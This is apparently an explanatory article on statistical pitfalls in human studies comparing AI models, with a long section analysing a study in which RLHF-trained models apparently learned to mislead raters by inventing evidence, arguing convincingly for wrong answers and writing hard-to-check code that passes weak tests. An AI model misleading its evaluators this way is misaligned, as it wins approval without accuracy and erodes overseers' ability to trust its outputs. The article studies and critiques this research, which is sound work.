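# Statistical errors in human studies that compare AI models

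## What does a human study comparing AI models measure?

In a human study of AI models, people judge what two or more models produce, and researchers use the judgments to compare the models. Companies, academics and governments run these studies to support claims that one model is more helpful, more persuasive or more likely to mislead its users than another. They ask people because automatic scores often match human opinion poorly. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed about twenty years of criticism of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text. They concluded that human evaluation remains essential, but that poor documentation makes its results hard to replicate.

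In a simple study of this kind, two models answer the same 100 items (questions or prompts). Raters, whom papers also call annotators, evaluators or judges, approve or reject each output. If they approve 60 outputs from model A and 50 from model B, the researchers report a ten-percentage-point advantage for A. Some of that advantage may be due to chance, and its meaning depends on what exactly the raters judged and which people and questions the claim covers.

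### Ratings, preferences and judgments of correctness

For a rating, the rater scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. For a pairwise preference, the rater sees two outputs for the same item side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. For a judgment of correctness, the rater marks an output as right or wrong. Researchers can check that judgment against a gold label, the reference answer used to decide whether an output is correct.

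Some studies collect both ratings and preferences. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared texts that models wrote with instructions delivered in two ways. Three raters scored the same 50 pairs of texts from 1 to 5 on five writing qualities. In a separate study of 30 pairs, one rater per pair stated a preference.

Ratings and preferences can disagree about the same outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected the two independently for 500 pairs of outputs and found that they disagreed on 58% of the pairs. That figure overstates how often firm opinions conflicted, because it includes pairs with equal ratings where the preference was not a tie, and the inconsistent pairs tended to be close. But the format also affected which model looked better. The team built two improved versions of one base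 model, the first using preference data and the second using rating data. When people judged by preference, the first version beat the base model by 11.2 points and the second by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5. The second version's one-point lead under ratings could easily be luck, but the first version's lead of about six points under preferences had disappeared.

Preferences and ratings have different strengths. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings both ways. They agreed more closely in their preferences than in their ratings (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the preferences gave no scale for comparing one category of painting with another.

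The wording of the question also affects the result. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 raters converse with pairs of models drawn from a pool of 28. Raters declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner and 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The model Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style. Readers often cannot check the wording, because many papers leave it out. An earlier survey, which Gehrmann and colleagues summarize, covered 478 quality questions from published studies, and the papers did not give the exact question for 65% of them.

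Studies also differ in whether each rater judges both models or only one. In a within-rater design, each rater judges both, so a rater's strictness affects both models' scores and cancels out of the difference. However, outputs a rater has already seen can influence later judgments, an effect called carry-over. In a between-rater design, each rater judges only one model, which rules out carry-over from the other model but takes more raters for the same precision. Pairwise preferences are always within-rater because each rater compares outputs from both models. Ratings and judgments of correctness can be collected with either design.

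### Approval is not correctness

Only a gold label can show that a rater made a mistake. Take model A's 100 outputs, with invented numbers:

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output correct by the gold label | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Output wrong by the gold label | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table.

- **Correctness** is the share of outputs that are right by the gold label: 50 of 100, or 50%. Raters have no influence on it.
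- **The approval rate** is the share of outputs that raters judge correct: 60%.
- **The evaluation error rate** is the share of judgments that disagree with the gold label. Raters approved 15 wrong outputs and rejected 5 correct ones, which makes 20%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct: 15 of 50, or 30%.
- **The true positive rate** is the share of correct outputs that raters judge correct: 45 of 50, or 90%.

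(Statisticians also speak of a false positive when a test detects a difference that does not exist. The rate in the table concerns raters' mistakes, not the test's.)

Suppose further training raises the approval rate from 60% to 66%. The model might now get 60 of 100 items right instead of 50, while raters stay as discerning as before and approve 54 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones. The evaluation error rate then falls to 18%. Alternatively, the model might still get only 50 right, with raters approving the same 45 correct outputs but 21 wrong ones instead of 15. The evaluation error rate then rises to 26%, and the false positive rate rises from 30% to 42%. We would expect this second pattern if the model had become more convincing without becoming more accurate, a possibility that Wen and colleagues set out to test in 2024.

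### The estimand

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate in a stated population of items and raters. "A is ten points better than B" is not an estimand until the researchers specify which items and raters it covers, which outputs from each model are compared, and under what conditions the raters work.

The result of a comparison applies to a particular mix of items, and a different mix can reverse it. Suppose half of the 100 items are short factual questions and half are questions about long documents. Raters approve 40 of A's 50 factual answers but only 20 of its 50 document answers. For B the counts are 25 and 25, so A leads 60 to 50. For users who ask about long documents nine times out of ten, the same approval rates give A 44% and B 50%.

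Even with the mix settled, a study can measure how models perform on these particular items or how they would perform on the larger population the items represent. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are always less certain, because the choice of items adds random variation. According to NIST's *New Report* on that publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

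A study's results also depend on which raters it samples. In the data of Petrova and colleagues, Mistral's magistral-medium model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over; in the same age groups in Britain, it ranked second and tenth. The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and so has an interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. Raters also picked their own conversation topics, so the differences between age groups may reflect their topics as much as their tastes. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which used marketing tasks, found that model scores were broadly consistent among raters aged 25 to 64, with larger shifts mainly in groups that supplied fewer than 200 evaluations each.

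Raters' expertise can change which model wins individual comparisons without changing the overall ranking. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 2,885 comparisons in which two experts agreed with each other and so did two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha attributes the matching rankings largely to the gaps between those six models, and estimates that with ten models over the same range, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking.

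What a study measures also depends on how researchers choose the outputs, because a language model usually gives a different answer each time it runs on the same prompt. Researchers may show raters one output per item, average over several, or use a second model to pick the best of several, as Bansal and colleagues did. The last method measures the model together with its selector. The model's settings matter too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) advises against lowering a model's "temperature", which controls its randomness, just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behavior under study.

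The conditions are the circumstances in which raters judge, such as their time limit, tools, pay and reference material. A false positive rate measured with raters who had two minutes and no search engine may be a poor estimate of the rate for a professional with an afternoon and a browser. Paying by the task rewards speed. Some conditions turn out not to matter much. In *PixelBench* (2026), ten raters with art backgrounds ranked models' pixel art on 100 tasks. Eight raters saw a reference image and two did not, and the two groups' model rankings correlated at 0.97. This is thin evidence because one group had only two raters, though other ways of splitting the ten into two and eight gave similar correlations. Other conditions matter unexpectedly. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a crowdsourced study that gave different results when run on different days of the week.

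Public arenas, websites where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote, leave most of these choices to the visitors. According to Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora (2026), whose paper *PANEL* presents software for laboratory studies, an arena can show which released system people prefer overall but does not support comparing two versions of a laboratory's own model among screened raters. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's arena, describes the arena's ranking as a measure of relative preference rather than task performance, and lists the mix of prompts, the user population and self-selection among the factors that influence it.

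### How much of the difference is luck?

In the earlier example of 60 approvals against 50, we assume for now that all 200 judgments come from different raters on different items. If the researchers repeated the study with new raters and items, they would probably not get a difference of exactly ten points again. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies across such repetitions. Here it is about 5 points for each model's approval rate and 7 points for the difference.

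A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the example, it runs from 4 points in B's favor to 24 points in A's. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers repeatedly compute such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them will on average contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the method, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

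The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assumed true difference, usually zero, and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. In the example it is about 0.15. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this one is not. That does not show that the models are equal, since the interval also includes a 20-point lead for A. Nor is 0.15 the probability that they are equal. Such misreadings are common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found them in every group, including methodology instructors.

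Greenland and colleagues stress that we cannot tell from a small p-value which of the assumptions behind it failed. The models may differ, the judgments may not have been independent, or the researchers may have run several analyses and published the most striking one.

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. If the true approval rates are 60% and 50%, a study with 100 independent judgments per model has a power of only about 30%. To reach the customary 80%, it would need nearly 400 per model. In one survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, the median human evaluation covered 100 texts. Smaller differences require far more data. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,000 items, even if both models answer the same items and randomness in their answers adds no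 noise to the scores.

Using the same items for both models helps make the comparison more precise. Suppose raters approve both outputs on 46 items, only A's on 14, only B's on 4, and neither on 36. The totals are still 60 and 50, but hard items now lower both models' scores, and analyzing the item-by-item differences gives an interval from about 2 to 18 points. The same totals can therefore be statistically significant or not, depending on the study's design.

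Chance affects the result through the items, the raters, and repeated sampling from the model. Another set of 100 items would contain more or fewer questions that suit A, and if the models answered the same items again, some outputs would change from right to wrong. The relative amounts of variation from items and from repeated sampling can differ between tasks even when average scores match. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent between attempts at the same question, but their scores varied more between questions. The reverse was true when they judged whether arguments were logically valid. Collecting more outputs per item reduces the noise from repeated sampling but not the noise from the choice of items.

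Variation among raters is the source of uncertainty that published intervals most easily leave out. In *Video2World* (2026), a test of AI coding agents that build interactive worlds from videos, three raters judged each of 81 comparisons, and all three agreed on the direction of preference in only 31. The paper's intervals show how the scores might change with other source videos. As the paper states, they hold the group of raters fixed, so they don't show how much the scores would change with different raters.

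## How did one widely cited study test whether training makes models mislead people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

A model can win more approval by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They posted the paper in September 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their models dated from 2023 and had seven billion parameters each, which was small even then, so we can infer little from the results about the error rates of current systems.

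Earlier researchers had made misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive its readers or by training it on examples of sabotage. Wen and colleagues tested whether models would learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, which they called "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). They used training that they described as standard practice. If the effect was real, they expected approval to rise by more than any gain in correctness could explain, and the evaluation error rate and false positive rate to rise as well.

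### Two tasks and three ways of training

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question had four options, but the researchers kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between the two and write an argument for its choice. The answer treated as correct came from three to five people who had answered the question with no time limit.

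The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Each unit test runs the program on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. Problems had an average of 34 unit tests.

For each task, the researchers first taught a model to imitate existing answers. They used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The result is the "initial model", and applying RLHF to it gave the "trained model". There were three settings, which differed in the source of the reward:

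- **Reading with a general reward.** The reward model learned from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, one of the public arenas.
- **Reading with a task-specific reward.** The reward model learned from earlier human judgments of answers and arguments like the ones in the study.
- **Programming.** There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem.

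The researchers chose the programming reward after a pilot in which raters mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward's correlation with the raters' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. This makes the programming result less surprising than the reading results, because the researchers trained the model to pass a couple of easy tests and the raters checked its programs in much the same way.

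### Which items did the raters see?

According to the main text, the researchers "randomly sample 250 questions" from each dataset. According to a footnote, they focused on a different set of questions earlier in the study and reweighted them later. Only an appendix describes the actual procedure. The researchers first drew 200 questions that the initial and trained models either both got right or both got wrong, balancing the two kinds. They then drew 50 questions that only one of the models got right.

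The sample therefore had three strata (groups of items sampled separately, each at its own rate), and the researchers chose its mix of items. They weighted each judgment according to the sampling procedure to estimate correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate for the whole dataset. They computed the false positive rate only on items that both models had answered wrongly.

A reader who skipped the footnote and appendix would have only one reason to suspect any of this, an oddity in the results. The two reading settings started from the same initial model, but its evaluation error rate is 40.8% in one and 42.9% in the other. An item's stratum depends on whether the trained model got it right, and the two settings had different trained models, so different samples or weights could explain the gap. Chance differences between raters could also explain it.

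### Who judged the outputs, and how?

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten arguments as training. The researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, especially people who accepted whatever argument the model produced, and kept 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after removing those who had apparently used ChatGPT to do the work or who wrote careless tests. The results therefore come from raters who had already shown some resistance to bad arguments. Unscreened raters might have approved more wrong answers from both models.

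Raters on the reading task saw the question, the passage, both options, and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages were up to nearly 4,000 words long, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read, so raters had to search for the relevant part. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could write test cases and run the program. The interface blocked copying, which made it harder to paste the code into a chatbot.

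The researchers assigned items at random and did not tell raters which model had produced each output. No rater judged the same question twice, because seeing it again might make it easier to judge.

The whole study took about 150 hours of human work, which is roughly what one judgment per output would require. At that rate, the two reading settings would take about 50 hours, programming would take 76 hours at the raters' average time, and a smaller follow-up would take some more.

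Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as rejection. This rule affects every rate in the study, because an unsure rater is counted as catching an error if the output is wrong and as making a mistake if it is right. Approval can also rise just because raters move from "unsure" to "probably correct".

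The pay discouraged the unsure option. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. Programming raters were paid on this scale:

| Rater's judgment | Pay per program |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100% confident | $9 |
| Correct, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Incorrect, 75% confident | $2 |
| Incorrect, 100% confident | $1 |

A programming rater who thinks a program is equally likely to be right or wrong earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting doubt. A rater who cared only about money would always claim to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payment scheme does not reward raters for reporting their confidence honestly, and they advise against reading the reported levels as probabilities.

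### What did the study find?

In all three settings, raters approved the trained model's outputs more often and made more mistakes about them.

| Setting | Change in approval rate | Evaluation error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF | Raters whose error rate rose | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% | 0.003 |
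| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% | 0.003 |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% | 0.049 |

The p-values come from a paired test that compared each rater's error rate on the two models. Correctness hardly changed; in the general-reward setting it fell by 1.8 points.

The abstract gives the rise in the false positive rate as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The reading figure comes from the task-specific setting, but the rise in the general-reward setting was almost the same, at 23.5 points.

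The raters on the reading task found it hard even with the initial model. They were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. With the model trained on the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

We can estimate where the extra approvals came from if we assume that the published rates all use the same weights. With the general reward, raters approved about nine more wrong outputs per 100 and almost the same number of correct ones, as the researchers had predicted. With the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate rose by 15.6 points while their approval rate rose by only 6.0. If correctness barely changed, raters must have approved about 11 more wrong outputs per 100 and about five fewer correct ones. So in that setting, training made the model's wrong outputs more convincing but its correct ones less convincing, and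 the hypothesis does not explain the second effect.

Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the raters' comments to see what training had changed. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the initial model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. On the programming task, the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, but the rater caught the error in the first and missed it in the second. The researchers picked such examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it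 was.

### Checks within the study

Records of the raters' work suggest that they didn't put less effort into judging the trained model, which could have been another explanation for the result. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both models. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But if the reading raters always ran out of time, the limit probably affected their judgments, and the effect of training might be larger or smaller for people who could finish the passage.

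The researchers also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Raters judged 160 of the 250 items, chosen at random. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. The researchers concluded that their training code worked and that the flawed rewards had caused the misleading behavior.

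This is good evidence for programming but weaker evidence for reading, because the study counted "unsure" ratings as rejections. The control rewarded the model only for choosing the right option, so nothing in the training improved its arguments. Raters often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which alone would have kept the false positive rate down.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only two kinds of task, did not compare raters of different ability, and asked only whether an output was correct. They still expected the findings to extend to other tasks, and warned that developers who spot-check their own models could be fooled in the same way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on abrupt changes in model behavior during training, does not repeat the experiment but cites the 9.4-point gain in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as evidence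 that the model learned to exploit human biases.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025, later presented at ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that the training had been standard. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they argue that this study is poor evidence of how much that happens in practice because of faults they found in its code.

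Chandna and colleagues originally meant to build on the study. When they ran its code for the general-reward reading setting, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly, as in the original. But each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The initial model that Wen's team released also gave mostly one letter, answering B for 88.5% of questions.

They traced this to missing text. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

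This changes the meaning of one of the study's main findings. Guessing gets 50% right on questions with two options. By Chandna and colleagues' reading of the original results, the model scored about 52% before training and about 50% after, which is close to guessing both times. The model had few chances to learn to do better during training, so persuasion was nearly the only way it could raise its reward.

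Chandna and colleagues are almost right when they write that the original paper never mentions these features. An appendix table lists what each model received in training, and it omits the story for the reward models. But it also omits the story for the language model, which did receive part of it, so readers could not have worked out the setup from the table.

The critics then repeated the training for the general-reward reading setting, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also revised the reward model's prompt. This time, correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

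The critics then removed the full text again and kept their other changes. Correctness stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while correctness falls, did not return. This weakens the critics' claim that the missing text entirely explains that pattern, since the newer model, the new prompts, or both were enough to remove it. They did not test those two changes separately, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

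The evidence is weaker for programming. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that raters struggled to read. The critics did not retrain a programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded it for deceiving people as such, so in their view the behavior was still unintended. They had kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They said shortening inputs is common in widely used training software, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also accepted that intent is a matter of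 degree and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

The argument about the reward model is partly convincing, since real raters do approve things they have not checked. But the study's own raters could see the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The reply is less convincing about the shortened stories. A company may have to trim its inputs, but it would be unlikely to train a model on questions that the remaining text usually can't answer. The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", meaning a model built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. That is a weaker claim than the paper's original one, that the problem appears under standard practice.

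No one seems to have repeated the human part of the study since. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a related experiment with a similar result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. But the experiment measured the language of the responses, not how often raters mistook wrong answers for correct ones.

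Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study either. Their critique concerns how the models came to behave as they did. Even if it is entirely correct, 45 people still judged these models' outputs and apparently made more mistakes on those produced after the training. Neither the critique nor the reply addresses the separate, statistical question of whether the judgments support increases as large as those reported.

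## What happens when the items are not a random sample?

Wen and colleagues chose how many of their 250 items to take from each of three strata instead of drawing them all at random. This is legitimate and often sensible, but the raw results then describe an artificial mix of items, and adjusting them to match the real mix usually makes them less precise. The loss of precision may be large for one of the study's main claims, that correctness did not improve.

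### Why sample unevenly?

Human judgments are expensive, and some items are more useful than others. If two models both translate a sentence perfectly, paying people to compare the translations does little to show which model is better. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) point out in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* that items on which all models do very well or very badly hardly affect a ranking. Researchers may also need more of a rare kind of item than a random sample would contain. For example, they need wrong outputs to estimate a false positive rate, and a good model produces few.

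Wen and colleagues favored items that both models got right or both got wrong, because these allow a direct comparison. They added the 50 discordant items, which only one model answered correctly, to estimate rates for the whole dataset.

### How weights restore the real mix

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 items, divided as below. The population shares are invented, because the study's appendix does not give the real ones.

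| Stratum | Items in dataset | Items in sample | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 450 | 100 | 22% | 4.5 |
| Both models wrong | 250 | 100 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Only one model right | 300 | 50 | 17% | 6 |

An item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection. Each both-right item in the sample stands for 4.5 items in the dataset, and each discordant item stands for 6. Statisticians call the resulting average the inverse-probability estimator, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

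estimate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the result for a sampled item (say, 1 if the rater approved the output and 0 if not), πᵢ is that item's chance of selection, and N is the number of items in the dataset.

A model that got 25 of the 50 discordant items right is right on 125 of the 250 items in the sample, or 50%. With weights, it is right on 100 × 4.5 + 25 × 6 = 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The unweighted figure is almost meaningless because the researchers fixed the numbers of both-right and both-wrong items in advance, so both models in any pair would score between 40% and 60%.

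The uncertainty also has to be calculated stratum by stratum. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

Σ Wₕ² × Sₕ² / nₕ

where Wₕ is a stratum's share of the dataset, Sₕ² is the variance of the results inside it, and nₕ is the number of items sampled from it. The exact formula, which Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, set out, gives a somewhat smaller variance when the sample covers much of a fixed dataset. For a given total number of items, the variance is lowest when each nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ, a rule called Neyman allocation. In plain terms, researchers should take more items from strata that are large and strata where the results vary.

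A common measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the table above it is 1,000² / 4,450, or about 225, so the 250 items are about as informative as 225 items from a random sample. If the shares were instead 25% both right, 25% both wrong and 50% discordant, as they would be if two models guessed independently between two options, the effective sample size would be 160. That mix may be closer to the general-reward reading setting, where both models' correctness was near chance.

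### Did correctness really stay the same?

Effective sample size is only a rule of thumb. It works when results vary by about the same amount in every stratum, but the difference in correctness doesn't. That difference is zero whenever both models are right or both are wrong, so the weighted estimate of the change in correctness depends on only the 50 discordant items of the study's 250.

If 30% of the dataset is discordant and the two models split those items about evenly, the standard error of the difference is 0.30 × √(1/50), or about 4 points. The 95% interval is then about 8 points either way. In the general-reward setting, where correctness fell by 1.8 points, the interval would run from a fall of 10 points to a gain of 6 or 7. The trained model would have won one or two fewer than 25 of the 50 discordant items to produce the observed fall.

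The answer depends heavily on the discordant share. The last column below shows the results of Miller's item-by-item formula for an ordinary random sample of 250 items.

| Discordant share of dataset | Standard error, 50 discordant items | Standard error, random sample of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
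| 87% | 12.3 points | 5.9 points |

When more than 20% of all items are discordant, the stratified design is worse for this purpose than a random sample, because it includes fewer discordant items.

The extreme rows are plausible because the initial reading model answered B on 88.5% of questions. If the trained model were as one-sided as the models Chandna and colleagues retrained, and answered B 98% of the time, it would disagree with the initial model on about 13% of questions. If it answered A 98% of the time, they would disagree on about 87%.

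This matters because the study's argument compares the rise in approval with the change in correctness. In the task-specific reading setting, approval rose by 6 points, but if the discordant share were 30%, a real 6-point gain in correctness could have appeared as no change. The approval gain also has an error of roughly 5 points if raters' judgments are independent and close to evenly split. The comparison of approval with correctness is therefore weak evidence in that setting, but the finding keeps some support because the rise in the raters' error rate would still need explaining. Correctness also fell slightly when Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, which favors the original claim.

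Researchers can avoid relying on a non-random sample for correctness by checking every answer in the test set against its gold label. This needs no raters, so they can use the human sample only to measure approval. Wen and colleagues had to check both models' answers anyway to sort the items. On a test set of 2,000 items with a 30% discordant share, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points. That figure covers only the uncertainty about other questions of the same kind, and the choice of items would add no sampling error to results for the test set itself.

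Averaging the scores of several answers to each question also helps. In a worked example, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this roughly halves the noise in comparisons on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems.

### What can go wrong with weights

The simplest mistake is not publishing the weights, as Wen and colleagues' study did. Without the weights or the stratum shares, readers can't check the weighted rates or tell which row of the table above applies.

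*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes a similar correction in more detail. Its researchers rewrote test questions in different writing styles, but the rewriting failed more often at some difficulty levels than at others, which could have left too many easy questions. They grouped the original questions by the average score of all the models tested, then weighted each group by its share of the original dataset. Averaging over all the models kept the groups from reflecting one model's weaknesses.

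Researchers may also weight the headline rates but run their significance tests on the unweighted data. Wen and colleagues calculated their p-values from each rater's error rates but do not say whether they weighted those rates. If they did not, the p-values apply to an artificial population that is 40% both-right, 40% both-wrong and 20% discordant, and results for that population can differ from results for the dataset. Suppose training raises the raters' error rate by 10 percentage points on both-wrong items, lowers it by 10 points on both-right items and leaves it unchanged on discordant items. The unweighted error rate stays the same, but if the dataset is 45% both-right, 25% both-wrong and 30% discordant, the weighted rate falls by 2 points.

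Weights matter even more when researchers select items based on one model's mistakes. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), researchers used various "adversary" models to filter two language-understanding datasets, keeping the harder examples. The ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of adversary. With the strongest adversaries, most models' scores fell between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change the ranking. Zouhar and colleagues similarly warn that using a model's own outputs to find difficult items puts that model at a disadvantage when it is evaluated on them. Wen and colleagues' design is fairer in this respect because it treats the initial and trained models alike.

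Changing which questions to focus on partway through a study, as Wen and colleagues did, can also cause problems. Adding a stratum later does no harm if the researchers decide to do so without looking at the judgments. But if early results influence how many items they add, ordinary confidence intervals may no longer be valid.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect by simulation, using 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already judged in full. They used a pilot sample to decide where to collect more judgments, then pooled all the judgments. The estimates were off by up to 1.8 points on average, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 75% to 91% of the time. A pilot can make a stratum look uniform by chance. The rule then assigns few further judgments to that stratum, so the misleading pilot judgments largely determine its average. A different way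 of combining the pilot and later judgments removes the bias, but in their tests it had about 19% more squared error than a one-stage sample, even when the pilot did not influence the allocation.

Adding items late can also confound the stratum with the date of rating. If raters judge all the discordant items last, they are more practiced or more tired by then, and weighting cannot separate this effect from the difference between the strata.

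### Selected outputs and self-selected prompts

Researchers can also select among outputs. If a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly and raters see one output per question, half of the outputs they see will be correct. If the model generates four outputs per question and a perfect selector picks the best, 94% will be. Comparing the best of four outputs from model A with a single output from model B therefore mainly measures the effect of the extra attempts. Weighting the items can't fix this, because the comparison now estimates a different quantity. Best-of-four results can be useful if people will use the model that way, but both models need the same number of attempts and the same selector.

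Developers can also select among whole models. According to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, and published only the best result. Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will on average be too high, because the company has selected for luck. With ten equal variants and a standard error of 2 points on each score, the average excess is about 3 points. An interval calculated as if the company had tested only one variant does not allow for this.

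Visitors write the prompts on an arena, so these prompts also have no known chance of selection. Singh and colleagues note that a 12,000-character limit excludes some longer and more complex inputs. Researchers can reweight the votes by topic or language if they know the mix they want, but arena visitors' coding questions may still differ from those of, say, a bank's programmers. Singh and colleagues found that training on more arena data improved models' results on a test made from arena prompts, but concluded that the gains did not carry over to broader abilities.

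### Getting more from fewer judgments

Some researchers choose the items on which models differ most. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models this way. For each pair, software searched a large pool for a varied set of prompts to which the two models gave the least similar answers. People then picked a winner or declared a tie, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. The ranking was plausible, with GPT-4-Turbo first and the much smaller Vicuna-13B last.

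Testing only prompts where two models disagree is a good way to find out which is better on those prompts, but it is less suitable for estimating how much better one is overall. Suppose two models are equally good on 95% of prompts and model A wins 70% of the rest. A study of the rest gives A a 70% win rate, but A's win rate over all prompts, counting ties as half, is 51%. Weighting the results can't recover the 51%, because most prompts had no chance of being selected. A study that needs both results could give every prompt some chance of selection, with a higher chance for prompts where the models disagree.

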